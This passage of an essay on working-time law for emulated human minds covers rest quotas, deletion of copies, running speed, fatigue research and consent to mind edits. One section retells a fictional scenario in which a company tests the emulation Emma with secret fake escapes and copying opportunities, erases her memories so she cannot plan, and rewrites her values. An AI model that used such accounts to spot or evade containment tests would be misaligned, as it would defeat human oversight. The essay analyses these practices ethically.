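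Readers commenting on *Superintelligence 18*, a reading-group post about Bostrom's 2014 book, also ran into this problem. One proposed "citizen units", each made up of a person and all her copies. A unit would have a fixed number of votes and a basic income, and would run its own affairs, which might include deleting members. Another reader objected that a unit allowed to kill members without penalty could surely abuse them too, and asked how the law would distinguish copies the unit may delete from copies who may leave. A defender of the idea conceded that it might need something like child protection services and a right to leave, with an annual limit tied to economic growth. These concessions bring back the protection of individual copies that the units were supposed to make unnecessary.

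The *employer's total hours* are probably the easiest to check, because an inspector could start from the hardware. But like Bostrom's tax on unbroken work, this unit protects a total amount of leisure without guaranteeing any to a particular worker. A firm could give all the leisure to a few thousand workers and none to the rest. The total might still be useful as a second check, since a large gap between it and the sum of the workers' records would suggest undeclared copies.

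Only the running copy, out of the four, achieves the purpose of a code meant to give every worker some time of her own.

### What an employer owes a copy before ending her

A rest quota for each running copy fails if the employer can delete her before the rest is due, so the code has to regulate deletion, or at least its timing. It must treat resets the same way, because an employer who returns a worker to that morning's state every evening gets the same result as one who deletes her and starts a new copy. Employers would want to delete copies even if rest were free, because, as Shulman points out, short-lived copies have no chance to drift away from the values and loyalties the employer tested for.

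Some copies might not want the four hours. A worker who expects to end this afternoon may prefer to end now, and Hanson expects emulations usually to have a right to suicide. But if waiving her time off saves the employer 4*c*, employers will choose workers who waive it. A rule could let her end early but still charge the employer 4*c*, which would go to a fund that pays for other workers' time off. Employers would then gain nothing by picking workers who give up their leisure.

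A stricter code could ban deletion and require retirement instead. Hanson suggests running retired copies at a thousandth of their former speed, partly because frequent endings might be stressful, and in his later book he calls slow retirement very cheap. It would not stay cheap for long with short-lived copies. A machine running at 1,000 times human speed finishes an eight-hour shift in 29 seconds, so if each copy retires after one shift, the machine produces 3,000 retirees a day. After eight clock hours there are 1,000 retirees, and together they use as much computing as the worker. By the end of the first day they use three times as much, so a ban on deletion would in practice prevent most short-lived copies from being made.

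Running a copy slowly during her time off only postpones the cost of her leisure, as does pausing her first. Suppose an employer pauses each copy after her shift, promises her four hours off later and invests the money in an economy that doubles every four weeks. If it waits 40 weeks, it needs to set aside only about a thousandth of the cost today. The copy notices no delay, but if the firm goes bankrupt in the meantime, she may never be restarted. The code therefore needs a deadline in clock time. There is a precedent in EU law. The Jaeger judgment of 2003 held that when an employer postpones a worker's daily rest, the compensating rest must directly follow the work it makes up for, because fatigue would otherwise accumulate. A paused copy accumulates no fatigue, so the deadline would instead protect her against the employer's default.

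### Does a deleted copy lose anything?

How much further the law should go depends on what the copy loses when it is deleted. Shulman draws on the philosopher Derek Parfit to explain why many workers might not mind deletion. Parfit argued that what matters in survival is not identity but "Relation R", which is psychological connectedness or continuity with the right kind of cause. Connectedness consists of direct links between a mind at two times, such as remembering an experience or carrying out an earlier intention. Continuity consists of overlapping chains of strong connectedness. For example, a woman of 80 may remember almost nothing of being eight, but she is continuous with the girl because her mind on each day since has been strongly connected to her mind on the day before.

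Suppose an employer saves a worker's state at 8 a.m., runs a copy until 4 p.m., deletes that copy, and starts another from the saved state. Relation R holds between the worker at eight and both copies, so the worker at eight will survive. But nobody continues from the first copy's mind at four. What she learned and decided that day is lost, although a near-twin with the same past and character lives on.

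Parfit's teletransporter leaves no such gap, because it destroys a traveller's body and builds an exact copy elsewhere that carries on from the traveller's last moment. In a 2009 survey that Shulman cites, over a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that the traveller survives, and slightly fewer that the traveller dies. Shulman notes that the question covers only an individual's "descendants" and not "copy-siblings", so the survey doesn't show that philosophers who accept survival by copying would also accept deletion because a sibling remains.

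Hanson (1994) wrote in *If Uploads Come First* that some people would find ending as a copy not much worse than being too drunk to remember a party, since "they" would lose only their experiences since the last copying. In his 2016 book, emulations regard a short-lived copy as a part of themselves that they choose not to remember. The comparison with forgetting captures the size of the loss, a few hours out of a life that otherwise continues, but it is weaker on who loses them. The guest who forgets the party still wakes up as the person who was there, while the copy does not wake up at all. The worker chose at eight in the morning not to remember, but by four o'clock the copy may have changed her mind.

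Asking the copies would not settle the matter, because competition would favour those who are content to end, as Hanson expects. The forum post *my attitude towards death* raises a similar possibility, that under continued evolution concern for one's own survival could give way to concern that some copy survives. A more basic problem is that a copy's agreement adds no evidence beyond what the original already believed. One respondent in *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025), a survey of people who work on preserving bodies or brains for possible revival, remarked that a faithful emulation of someone enthusiastic about surviving through emulation would, by definition, express the same enthusiasm. Contentment still matters because a copy who does not dread the end has a better afternoon.

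The same paper reports a view that identity consists mainly in memories, so creating and deleting branches may be permissible in some contexts as long as the memories persist. The 1,000-copy scheme fails that condition if all memories must persist, because nobody remembers the copies' working day, but meets it if most memories are enough, because the saved state still contains nearly everything each copy remembered.

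Bradley and Saad argue, against the relaxed view, that deleting a copy of their emulation Emma leaves nothing of that person, though they allow that a person may survive some kinds of memory erasure and even splitting in two. According to common-sense morality, destroying a person typically wrongs her seriously. If how bad a death is depends on what it takes away, Emma's could be much worse than a human's, since a digital mind might otherwise live indefinitely. The company could reply that Emma's life is so bad that ending it spares her something worse, but it cannot use this as part of a general defence, because it would be admitting to the other wrongs against her. Likewise, an employer who said that deletion spares copies from overwork would be admitting to overworking them.

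The computer scientist Scott Aaronson offers a standard between these in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013). He opposes any irreversible destruction of knowledge, thoughts or perspectives, except possibly by their owner, and thinks it worse the more valuable the thing is, the longer it took to make and the harder it is to replace. By that measure, deleting a copy after one routine shift destroys far less than deleting her after ten years of independent life. A law based on this standard could let employers end copies after a few hours but require a copy's own consent, or forbid deletion, once she has lived independently for long enough. Any threshold would be arbitrary, and employers would end many copies just before it.

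The dispute matters for a ban on deletion, but much less for the quota. Even if deletion is no worse than forgetting, the copy still lived through the eight hours of work, just as someone who will not remember a night shift still has to get through it. Anyone defending the scheme as a way of giving workers leisure therefore needs to argue that a sibling's holiday can stand in for the deleted copy's own. Relation R does not imply this, even if the copy survives in her siblings.

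### Which hours are free?

Time off has to be conscious, free of the employer's tasks and open to choice, which rules out a *pause*.

*Sleep* is also mostly unconscious, though it is part of what human rest periods are for. If sleep counted as time off, someone who worked 16 hours and slept for eight would meet the quota of one hour off for every two worked without having any free time. The quota should therefore come on top of sleep. That makes long-lived workers more expensive. A worker who sleeps for eight hours and divides the other 16 in the required ratio works for 10 hours and 40 minutes and costs 2.25*c* per worked hour, against 1.5*c* for a copy who ends before she needs to sleep. Without the quota, they would cost 1.5*c* and *c*, which is the same ratio, so the quota doesn't change the relative cost advantage of short-lived copies.

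Training can be enjoyable, and a worker might choose to study in her own time. In 2021 the EU Court of Justice ruled that training a Romanian municipality required of an employee was working time, even though it took place away from his usual workplace and outside his normal hours. The same test would work for emulated workers, so time spent on a course would count as work if the employer required it.

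*Standby* has produced the most case law, because EU law treats every hour as either working time or rest. The Court first ruled on doctors on call in Valencia, in the Simap judgment of 2000. It counted all the hours they had to spend at the health centre as working time, but when they only had to be reachable, it counted only the time they actually worked. In Jaeger, it counted the whole of a hospital doctor's on-call shift, even though he had a bed and could sleep when nobody needed him. In the Matzak judgment of 2018, it extended working time to the standby hours of a Belgian volunteer firefighter who waited at home but had to reach the station within eight minutes.

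Since 2021 the general test has been whether the employer's constraints "objectively and very significantly" limit the worker's freedom to manage her time and pursue her own interests. The amount of notice she gets and the frequency of calls both matter a great deal. A Slovenian television technician who had an hour to return to his post had a weaker claim than Matzak. A part-time Dublin firefighter had at most ten minutes, but he could drive a taxi while he waited and turn down a quarter of the calls, and the Court indicated that this was probably not working time.

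For emulated workers, the test has to measure notice in subjective time. At 1,000 times human speed, Matzak's eight minutes of clock time are five and a half subjective days, enough for a short holiday, while eight subjective minutes pass in about half a second. Many employers would not need standby, because they could keep a saved state and start a copy when a call came, or let the worker rest at high speed. Standby would mainly affect workers who have learned things since their last save, such as an engineer who has been following a fault since that morning.

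One part of the test fits emulated workers badly. The Slovenian technician lived near a transmitter on a mountain, where there was little to do. The Court held that the lack of nearby leisure opportunities did not count, because the employer had not imposed it. An emulated worker's employer, however, may have designed the worker's virtual surroundings. Where the employer controls those surroundings, a code would have to treat anything missing from them as a constraint that the employer imposes.

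*Monitored recreation* should not count as time off if the employer uses it to assess the worker, whether or not she finds out. Hanson expects emulations to agree that employers and others may sometimes place them in simulations they cannot tell from reality, and he expects the suspicion of being in one to make them especially loyal in unusual situations. A worker who thinks her weekend may be a loyalty test has reason to behave as if she were at work. Recreation recorded for safety or for an outside inspector can still count, provided that the employer never sees the results.

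*Solitude* counts as time off when the worker chooses it. A copy may have no choice, because in Hanson's 1994 account the original keeps the job, the painting and the spouse while the copy starts from scratch. He also thought an upload with no connection to the world would probably go mad or attempt suicide. A worker left alone for four hours in an empty virtual room would be conscious and free of tasks, but would have almost nothing to choose between. In his 2012 talk, Hanson expects employers to copy whole teams together, with most friendships and love affairs inside the team. A code could address the copy's isolation by requiring that members of such a team get time off at the same moment and speed, so that they can spend it together.

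## Should running speed and continuous operation be limited?

Working-time laws count hours by the clock. This works as long as everyone experiences an hour at the same rate, but how much time an emulated worker experiences in an hour would depend on its running speed.

| | 1/1,000 of human speed | 1,000 times human speed | 1,000,000 times human speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjective time in one clock second | 1 millisecond | 17 minutes | 11.6 days |
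| Subjective time in an eight-hour clock shift | 29 seconds | 333 days | 913 years |
| Subjective time in a 30-day complaint procedure | 43 minutes | 82 years | 82,000 years |
| Clock time for a subjective century | 100,000 years | 37 days | 53 minutes |

An emulated worker running at 1,000 times human speed experiences an eight-hour shift as 8,000 hours of unbroken work. The EU's rule of 11 hours' rest in every 24 also fails, though less obviously. If she runs at the same speed during work and rest, she gets the share of time off that legislators intended, but in subjective time she works for a year and a half without stopping and then has 15 months off.

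An employer who can vary running speed can also distort the share of time that counts as leisure. Suppose a worker spends 20 subjective hours working at 8,000 times human speed and four hours off at 1,000 times. The work takes 9 seconds of clock time and the leisure takes 14.4, so she is off duty for 62% of clock time but about 17% of subjective time.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky, in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, raise the same problem with a prison sentence. A fast upload sentenced to four years could experience millennia if the sentence is measured by the clock, or finish in a couple of days if it is measured in subjective time. They formulate a "Principle of Subjective Rate of Time", under which subjective duration is what counts when the duration of an experience matters in itself. They do not argue for the principle. There is also a practical reason to apply it to working hours,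 because how much a worker tires, or gets done in an evening off, depends on how much subjective time has passed for her.

### What speed costs

Grace (2015), in *Time flies when robots rule the earth*, sets out the reasoning behind Hanson's assumption that running cost is proportional to speed. A mind that runs twice as fast needs about twice the computing power but roughly the same amount of memory. If computing costs *a* per subjective hour, storage costs *m* per clock hour and the running speed is *r*, a subjective hour costs

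$$a + \frac{m}{r}$$

At high speeds the storage term is negligible, leaving the constant cost *c* used above. At very low speeds storage dominates, and slowing down further saves almost nothing. Hanson's middle estimate puts that point at a ten-billionth of human speed, at which a mind would experience about a year over the age of the universe.

Running an emulated worker's leisure faster shortens her employer's wait. Twelve subjective hours off take 43 clock seconds at 1,000 times human speed and 5.4 seconds at 8,000 times. The higher speed needs eight times the hardware for an eighth of the time. If she works twelve-hour days at 1,000 times human speed, running her leisure at 8,000 times raises the number of workdays in a clock day from 1,000 to about 1,780.

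By the same arithmetic, a speed cap gives nobody any rest. If the law limits everyone to 100 times human speed, an employer can replace one worker running at 1,000 times with ten copies running at 100. The hardware bill, the hours of work and the share of time off all stay the same. The employer loses only on tasks that ten copies cannot divide.

### Harms that come from speed itself

A fast worker with generous time off may still be cut off from other people. In *Ethics of brain emulations*, Sandberg (2014) argues that signal delays would isolate a very fast emulation from distant places, and that biological people would seem extremely slow to it. Human rights usually depend on dealings with other people and institutions, so he concludes that emulated people need access to real-time interaction and perhaps a right to contact the world outside their simulation. Gizmodo's report on a talk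 he gave, *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?*, uses the term "time-rate rights" for the question of whether an emulation may live in real time.

At 1,000 times human speed, a worker waits almost three hours for a human friend who takes ten seconds to answer. A signal to a city 3,000 kilometres away and back takes at least 20 subjective seconds. Hanson puts the limit for comfortable meetings in virtual reality at 15 kilometres. He also expects speeds to cluster at a few levels, roughly a factor of eight apart, so the worker would have company at her own speed. The people she lost touch with would mostly be those at other speeds, such as a husband who never uploaded. If she slows to his speed for one four-hour evening per subjective year, the visits take up 31% of her clock time, and about nine hours pass for him between them.

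Hanson argues against time-rate rights in *Random Rights Are Bad*. A law requiring every meal to come with free drinks, a waiter and a window seat would put food trucks out of business, and he thinks a right to live in real time would likewise eliminate lives that emulations would have chosen. A mind that runs at a thousandth of human speed would cost a thousand times as much if the law required it to run at full human speed.

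The objection is strong for slow minds, such as retirees living on small savings, but weaker for fast workers, because slowing them to human speed doesn't raise the cost of a subjective hour and the employer loses only time. Hanson accepts that limiting options sometimes helps people strategically, but asks for an argument in each case. Price competition is one such argument here, since a worker who gives up her visits can underbid one who keeps them. A reader replied to Hanson that emulations could simply waive rights they did not want. That would meet his objection, but competition would then determine who waives them.

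Slow institutions are a separate problem, which regulators can fix without slowing the worker. Emulated judges running at her speed could complete a 30-day procedure in 43 clock minutes, unless they had to wait for human witnesses. The worker could also choose to be paused until the decision, as long as the employer could not run another copy of her on the disputed terms in the meantime.

A worker running at 1,000 times human speed would finish a century-long career in five weeks, but would still experience all hundred years of it and would just see less of the world change. Hanson expects workers below that speed to see their jobs change before their careers end. If the economy doubles every four weeks, a century-long career spans 1.3 doublings at 1,000 times human speed and 13 at 100 times. A strict speed cap would therefore force workers to retrain repeatedly.

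### Does a fast hour count in full?

Counting subjective hours seems to assume that a subjective hour is worth as much to a worker at any running speed. Bostrom (2006) takes a similar view of desires in *Desire, time and ethical weight*, measuring their duration in subjective time. The question also matters for animals, some of which seem to take in more moments per second than humans do. In Rethink Priorities' *The subjective experience of time*, Jason Schukraft put the chance of morally relevant differences between species at about 70%.

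In *Welfare and Felt Duration* (2025), the philosopher Andreas Mogensen argues against the claim that a pain is worse merely because it feels longer, when its intensity and clock duration stay the same. He considers two accounts of what it is for a pain to feel longer.

On the cognitivist account, time seems to slow down when thoughts speed up relative to outside events. One student whose steering failed at 60 miles per hour said the few seconds before the car stopped seemed like five minutes. But Mogensen sees no reason why the speed of someone's thoughts should, in itself, make a pain worse.

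According to the quantum theory, experience comes in discrete frames, like a film, and an event feels longer when it contains more of them. Mogensen asks why the number of frames should matter. Perhaps pain stops between frames, and a higher frame rate packs the moments of pain more closely together. That would be worse, but only because pain would fill more clock time.

Emulations provide the most intuitive argument for the opposing view, that running speed doesn't affect how good a life feels. In one thought experiment, engineers record all the neural activity of a woman called Simone and, after her death, simulate her life several times, once in less than an hour and once over decades. Every version has the same experiences and none can tell how fast she is running, so surely each life feels equally good. Mogensen replies that experiences can be indistinguishable without being equally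 good or bad. On his account, two experiences are indistinguishable if their instants can be paired so that nobody could tell the members of any pair apart. A constant two-second pain is worse than a constant one-second pain, yet their instants can be paired in this way, because doubling every number between 0 and 1 gives every number between 0 and 2.

A reader of *Why I'm skeptical about using subjective time experience to assign moral weights*, Mogensen's summary of the paper, raised an objection that also applies to emulated workers. Lowering a processor's clock speed lengthens the delay between steps but does not slow the signals inside the processor. If nobody experiences anything during the delays, the fast and slow runs contain the same amount of experience, and Mogensen's comparison with a longer pain fails. But nobody knows whether experience stops between steps. Mogensen puts the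 chance of morally relevant differences at 10–30%, compared with Schukraft's 70%, and says his views on this are not very stable.

Working-time rules can largely avoid this dispute by forbidding employers to run leisure faster than work. The worker's share of time off is then the same by the clock and in subjective time, so she is protected whether or not Mogensen is right. If he is, a pleasant subjective hour at 8,000 times human speed is worth an eighth as much as the same hour at 1,000 times, and the worker loses value when her leisure is sped up; otherwise she loses nothing. In the twelve-hour example, the employer waits 38 seconds longer each day under this rule and pays for no extra computing.

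### More life per clock day

Opponents of speed limits can argue that speed gives workers more life per clock day, but this is a gain only if clock time is scarce. If money limits a worker's lifespan, the same budget buys the same number of subjective hours at any speed, and a fast worker spends it sooner. But if the emulation era lasts only a year or two by the clock, a worker at human speed lives only that long in it. Hanson makes the related point that instability in the surrounding civilisation limits how long slow retirees can expect to live.

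Savings can pay for more subjective time if a worker runs slower, because interest accrues by the clock. Suppose a retired worker has saved enough to pay for 100 subjective years, and her investments grow as fast as an economy that doubles every four weeks. At 1,000 times human speed, she runs out of money after about 95 clock days, having lived another 260 subjective years. At 900 times, her returns cover her costs indefinitely. A retiree might therefore slow down if she expects stability or speed up if she expects a collapse, which is a reason to let her choose her own speed.

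The argument from more life also depends on the subjective-rate principle. If Mogensen is right to reject it, a fast day contains no more pleasure than a slow one. If the principle is right, speed multiplies drudgery as well as pleasure, so it benefits only workers whose lives are already worth living.

### What fatigue does to human workers

The human evidence for limiting continuous operation comes largely from sleep research. *The cumulative cost of additional wakefulness* (Van Dongen, Maislin and colleagues, 2003), which Shulman cites, reports two laboratory experiments on a total of 48 healthy adults aged 21 to 38. One randomly assigned people to four, six or eight hours in bed per night for 14 nights. The other kept people awake for three nights in a row.

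People who spent four or six hours in bed each night got steadily worse on every cognitive task, and the four-hour group declined more. The deficits eventually matched those of people who had gone up to two whole nights without sleep. According to Soon's *What Do Two Weeks of Six-Hour Nights Do to Performance?* (2026), the six-hour group ended up as impaired as people who had missed one night, while the eight-hour group showed no reliable decline. People's ratings of their own sleepiness rose at first and then barely changed, so they were largely unaware of how impaired they had become. A rule that lets workers keep going until they feel tired would therefore fail to protect them.

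The researchers also fitted a statistical model to the results. Lapses of attention rose almost in proportion to the total time people had spent awake beyond 15.84 hours a day (standard error 0.73 hours). Someone awake for 18 hours a day builds up 30 excess hours in two weeks, and someone awake for 20 builds up 58. This supports a limit of about 16 subjective waking hours, but it does not establish a need for leisure, because a worker who spent all 16 hours working and slept for the other eight would stay close to the threshold.

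One night of recovery sleep may not reverse all the effects of sleep restriction. In *Neurobehavioral dynamics following chronic sleep restriction*, Banks and colleagues gave 142 adults four hours in bed for five nights, then one recovery night of zero to ten hours. Another 17 adults had ten hours in bed every night. According to the review *Dynamics of recovery sleep from chronic sleep restriction*, longer recovery nights improved people's ability to stay awake and their mental throughput, but vigilance, sleepiness and mood did not follow the same pattern. An employer who checks only one of these measures could put a worker back on the job too early.

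These experiments lasted days or weeks, and nobody has data on a mind that has worked for subjective centuries. An emulation would tire like a human only if the model included whatever causes human fatigue.

### What breaks are for if fatigue can be removed

If an employer resets an emulated worker to a rested state or edits out her tiredness, she makes no more mistakes in her fortieth hour of work than in her first, and the safety and output arguments for breaks largely disappear. But if the employer edits out only the tiredness, she still remembers forty hours of work and has done nothing else in that time. Neither resetting a worker nor deleting a copy undoes the hours already lived through.

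A break also lets a worker think about her situation, talk to others and decide whether to stay. Someone who never stops working has no chance to complain, however rested she feels. For this purpose the break has to be private and let her contact people outside the job, so a few minutes of simulated fresh air would not be enough.

Pausing an emulated worker gives her no rest, since she resumes with the same tiredness and the same half-finished thought. Running her extremely slowly is hardly different. At Hanson's middle estimate for the slowest useful speed, she experiences only about three milliseconds in a clock year. Measuring off-duty time in subjective hours prevents employers from counting either as time off.

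Pauses need their own rule because the world keeps changing while a worker is paused. At the growth rates Hanson expects, a worker paused for a year may return to find her skills worthless. But pausing can also help her if she controls it. She might pause while waiting for a court or a letter from a human friend, instead of living through the delay.

### Three possible rules

| Rule | Harm it addresses | What it leaves open | Main cost to the employer |
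|---|---|---|---|
| Speed cap | Isolation from slower people and institutions | Any amount of unbroken work | Slower completion of tasks that workers cannot divide |
| Cap on unbroken subjective work | Fatigue, and having no time to reflect or complain | Isolation | *c* for each hour of break |
| Right to choose one's speed off duty | Isolation from slower people, and rushed leisure | How much time off there is | Longer absences by the clock |

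The speed cap is the bluntest of these rules. Hanson lists "overly fast ems" among the likely market failures of an emulation economy, perhaps because of rivalry. A negotiator who thinks twice as fast as the other side gains an advantage, but if both sides double their speed, both pay more per clock hour and neither gains. Taxing or limiting speed in such contests could therefore make sense, but it would mainly benefit whoever pays for the hardware. Workers would benefit more from courts and inspectors that run at the workers' speed.

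A cap on unbroken work addresses overwork directly and applies equally at every speed. A 15-minute break after every six subjective hours of work would add only about 4% to the cost of a worked hour. Evidence from humans would justify a second limit of about 16 waking hours between sleeps for workers who still need sleep. Neither count should restart when the employer copies or resets the worker.

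Letting workers choose their own speed requires little extra computing but can cause long delays. If a worker at 1,000 times human speed spends four hours with human friends after every twelve-hour workday, she works for 43 seconds of clock time and is then away for four hours. Keeping her job continuously staffed would take more than 330 workers taking turns. Apart from storage, running them would cost no more per hour of work than if they all took their leisure at high speed. But after every evening off, each would have to catch up on 166 subjective days of other people's work. A code could instead guarantee a smaller allowance of slow time, counted in clock hours, and let workers save it for the people they most want to see.

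## Which changes to a worker's mind should be forbidden?

An employer with control over workers' minds could get around a limit on hours in five ways, the last of which does not directly alter anyone's mind.

| Intervention | What it does to the worker | How it could defeat a leisure rule |
|---|---|---|
| Changing desires or mood | She wants different things, or feels differently about the same things | She waives her time off or spends it working |
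| Erasing memories | She loses experiences and whatever she learned or decided during them | She remembers a shorter shift than the one she worked |
| Implanting beliefs | She believes in events that never happened | She reports a holiday she never had |
| Conditioning by distress | A thought comes to bring fear or pain, until she stops having it | She cannot bring herself to stop work or complain |
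| Trying many variants | She stays as she is, but the employer has deleted the copies who objected | Only workers who never ask for time off remain |

Suppose the law requires one hour off for every two worked, and an employer gives a worker four hours off after 20 hours of work. If the employer then erases her memory of 12 of those working hours, she remembers eight hours of work and four off. She would honestly tell an inspector that her employer had followed the law.

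An employer may be able to mislead a worker about her leisure without implanting a false memory. Implanting one would take a detailed understanding of how the brain stores memories, which Hanson expects people to lack. But an employer can give a worker one real weekend, save her state on Monday morning and reset her to it every Friday. After fifty weeks of work, she still remembers the weekend accurately but believes it has just ended and she is starting her first week. She may also turn down a better job because this one seems generous. This is another reason to count the hours a worker has lived rather than the hours she remembers.

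Shulman imagines employers going beyond training and experimenting with alterations to the emulation software that mimic drugs, neurosurgery or genetic changes. He expects most of these to leave the copy impaired or mentally ill, and a few to raise her productivity. He thinks employers might have to adopt alterations that increase the risk of insanity if they would be ruined by falling slightly behind their competitors. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, add that exact copies let an experimenter search for a mind's psychological weak points and then use what works on every other copy.

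### What OpenMind does to Emma

In Bradley and Saad's story about the emulation Emma, the company OpenMind uses all five methods on her. After AI systems cause a series of disasters in the 2030s, governments ban any AI more advanced than the leading model of 2030, but brain emulation remains legal. OpenMind emulates flies, mice and rhesus monkeys, then creates Emma from volunteers' merged brain scans. Her mind barely functions for the equivalent of several million years, then resembles that of someone dreaming or in a psychosis. After about another million years of trial and error, she can think coherently.

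The company then tests Emma's safety by secretly placing her in virtual situations that set her values against the interests of humanity. It often lets her think she has escaped into the real world and could copy herself, rewrite her own goals or exterminate her enemies. The company erases her memory after undesirable choices, and also regularly when she behaves well, so that she never has time to form a plan.

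OpenMind wants Emma to be useful as well as safe. It resets her to save the cost of her sleep and because her performance falls sharply after about a hundred subjective years. It tests which earlier state suits each task and finds that she does bureaucratic work best when she believes she has just had a nap and a vacation. The finding is fictional, so it isn't evidence about real emulations, but it shows why an employer might make a worker believe she has just had a holiday instead of giving her one.

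OpenMind automates much of the work on Emma's values. When an overseer flags a thought or habit, the system changes her parameters until that thought or habit disappears. Emma experiences these changes as repeated stress or fear. The same process makes her hold her new values deeply and feel that they are her own. The company then checks that she keeps them through social exclusion, betrayal and bereavement. As a last precaution, it gives her a strong aversion to reflecting on her values or trying to copy herself.

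All this takes about 10 million subjective years, or just under two years of clock time. Customers may then hire Emma for limited tasks, while copies of her interact in sealed virtual worlds for another 10 billion subjective years of tests. Finally, the company sells her to everyone, with special editions for militaries and totalitarian regimes.

### The charges, and the defence that she would agree

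Four of the ten wrongs that Bradley and Saad list bear most directly on working conditions.

*Brainwashing* is the systematic manipulation of Emma's beliefs and goals. When she starts to think that humans should not dominate AI systems, OpenMind deletes the belief. Much of this manipulation bypasses the way she normally forms beliefs.

The charge of *deception* covers Emma's false escapes and the pretence that testing is over. Bradley and Saad point out that people condemn much smaller lies, such as a false claim of military service made for personal gain, even if nobody is greatly harmed. OpenMind deceives Emma constantly, and not primarily for her benefit. A false holiday would fall under both this charge and the previous one.

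*Exploitation* concerns Emma's work, which she does without pay or free consent for a company that controls her completely. Paying her the market rate would not resolve the problem, because she has had no real chance to look for another job and no easy access to the money.

*Stunting* means holding back a worker's abilities. OpenMind rolls back any gain that exceeds its schedule and limits her capacity to improve herself or revise her values, although it enhances her memory and speed. An employer who resets a worker every evening would also be stunting her, because she could never improve at a skill such as the violin.

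OpenMind might answer that Emma likes her life. Bradley and Saad compare her with two imaginary willing servants. Steve Petersen's "Person-o-matic" makes people to order whose strongest desire is to serve. Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza's "Sun Probe" is a conscious spacecraft that dives joyfully into the sun for science. Bradley and Saad have doubts about both cases, but they point out that these minds have their values from the first moment, whereas Emma acquires hers through a long process that wrongs her. She should also be free to reconsider her values, and if she changed them, her earlier enthusiasm would no longer justify anything.

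They give four reasons why Emma's consent would not help either. She cannot consent in advance to the process that creates her willingness to consent. She cannot give informed consent while the company deceives her about nearly everything. Treatment that would normally cause serious harm and mainly benefits others requires stronger evidence of consent, just as donating a kidney to a stranger requires stronger evidence than having a routine operation. And her mind changes so drastically that agreeing at one stage does not guarantee that she would agree at the next.

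OpenMind also cannot make up for its treatment of Emma by giving her pleasures. Bradley and Saad borrow an example from Schwitzgebel, in which someone punches a colleague in the nose and then points out that he once supported her pay rise. His past support doesn't excuse the punch, and a few virtual years of video games would likewise not cancel what OpenMind did to Emma. An employer who grants all the required time off would therefore still have no right to edit a worker's mind.

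The paper extends the whole argument to near-term successors of today's AI systems, some of which it expects to merit moral consideration.

An ordinary employer has a weaker case for editing a worker's mind than OpenMind, which edits Emma largely to prevent a catastrophe. Editing out a bookkeeper's wish for free evenings isn't necessary to protect humanity. But the employer's case is stronger in one respect, because an emulated worker in the sense used here, unlike Emma, began as a particular adult who could be asked for consent beforehand.

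### When is consent free?

In *The Future of Slavery*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson treats control over a person's pain, actions and income as separate property rights, and calls someone a slave when another person owns all three. Owners have usually enforced their control with threats. The economist Bryan Caplan (2016) expects the same for emulated workers. An owner could run a few dozen copies under life-or-death incentives to find out what a worker can do, then threaten every other copy with horrible pain unless she does as well. Hanson argues in his book that employers would rarely find pain useful, since they rarely use it in advanced jobs today. Caplan answers in his Econlib review (2016) that free workers would quit if an employer tried it. Stalin's nuclear scientists could not quit, and fear motivated them powerfully.

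An employer who can edit a worker's mind may not need to threaten her, so a definition of coercion should cover edits as well as threats. A workable definition might count an edit as coercive if the employer makes it without asking, if refusing leaves the worker worse off than if nobody had asked, or if the employer has already changed her in a way that causes her to agree. Four kinds of consent test this definition.

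A person who signs a contract before being copied seems to consent freely, since her mind is unaltered and she can read the terms, take advice and refuse. *Sims and Vulnerability* (Chomanski, 2022) suggests that if emulation preserves personal identity, people could arrange protection for their emulated lives before the procedure. They could also agree to give up their leisure, which would bind perhaps a million copies for subjective centuries, each living with a choice she remembers making under quite different circumstances. Whoever signs the harshest contract also gets copied most. Bostrom and Shulman warn that one unusually compliant person could multiply into "an enormous exploited underclass", and they conclude that informed consent does not reliably protect even minds as capable as a human adult. A code could enforce advance promises that protect the copies and let each copy cancel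 those that expose her to edits.

*Consent at a subsistence wage* fails if the worker would lose her job by refusing, since without wages she soon stops running. Chomanski uses the philosopher Nicholas Vrousalis's definition of vulnerability, by which one person is vulnerable to another if she needs something to flourish that only he can provide and that he is free to withhold. Having more suppliers makes her less vulnerable. Chomanski therefore proposes that emulations pay competing agencies to protect them and switch when the service is poor. But a worker on a subsistence wage has nothing left for the fee, and one whose employer has already edited her may see no reason to switch. Competition between employers also does little to help if they all want the same edit.

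The law could make employers keep a worker running for 30 subjective days after she refuses an edit. This would cost 720*c*, where *c* is the cost of running her for a subjective hour, or less than 0.1% of the cost of a century-long career. The month would give her time to look for work, but there may be none for workers who refuse edits. It would be safer to forbid employers from making any job conditional on an edit.

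If a worker's mind has already been altered, her consent may only show that the first edit worked. Bostrom and Shulman worry about changes to a person's motives that also remove the desire to undo them. They suggest letting earlier saved states approve or veto later changes after seeing the effects. In practice, someone would save the worker's state, edit her, let her live with the result for a while, then restart the earlier state and show her the record.

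This has two weaknesses. First, if the earlier self says no, there are now two people, and the edited one may want to go on living as she is. Bradley and Saad raise a related objection to backups in general, asking what would ensure that nobody eventually destroys them. Second, an employer could restart the earlier self repeatedly and put the question differently each time. If each attempt had a 1% chance of success, 500 attempts would produce at least one yes more than 99% of the time. To prevent this, an independent body would have to ask the question only once and keep the answer.

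*Consent that she can withdraw* protects a worker only if she is still able to want to withdraw it. Emma's aversion to reflecting on her values would make the right to withdraw worthless. Also, if the only way to undo an edit is to return to the state saved before it, a worker who changes her mind after five years loses five years of her life. A code could therefore favor edits that a worker can switch off separately, and have them lapse after a fixed subjective period unless she renews them.

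### Therapy, training and self-chosen edits

All training changes a mind, so a ban on every change would forbid teaching someone to use a spreadsheet. Acceptable changes may differ from forbidden ones in how they are made. A worker takes in a lesson through her own perception and judgement, and she can decide that the teacher is wrong. This fits the complaint that OpenMind bypasses Emma's normal ways of forming beliefs, but it cannot be the only test, because distress can also change people through ordinary learning, without anyone editing the software. Training would also have to be judged by its effect on the worker, so a bookkeeping course would be allowed but one that punished employees for talking about time off would not.

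Therapy looks acceptable when the worker asks for it. She might want to dull the memory of an accident or be free of an addiction. Bostrom and Shulman count breaking unwanted habits among the benefits of being able to modify a mind. The same procedure becomes suspect when an employer offers it to someone who complains of overwork, because she would feel better and go back to the hours that made her ill. A separate clinic could first ask whether changing the job would solve the problem, and carry out any therapy without telling the employer.

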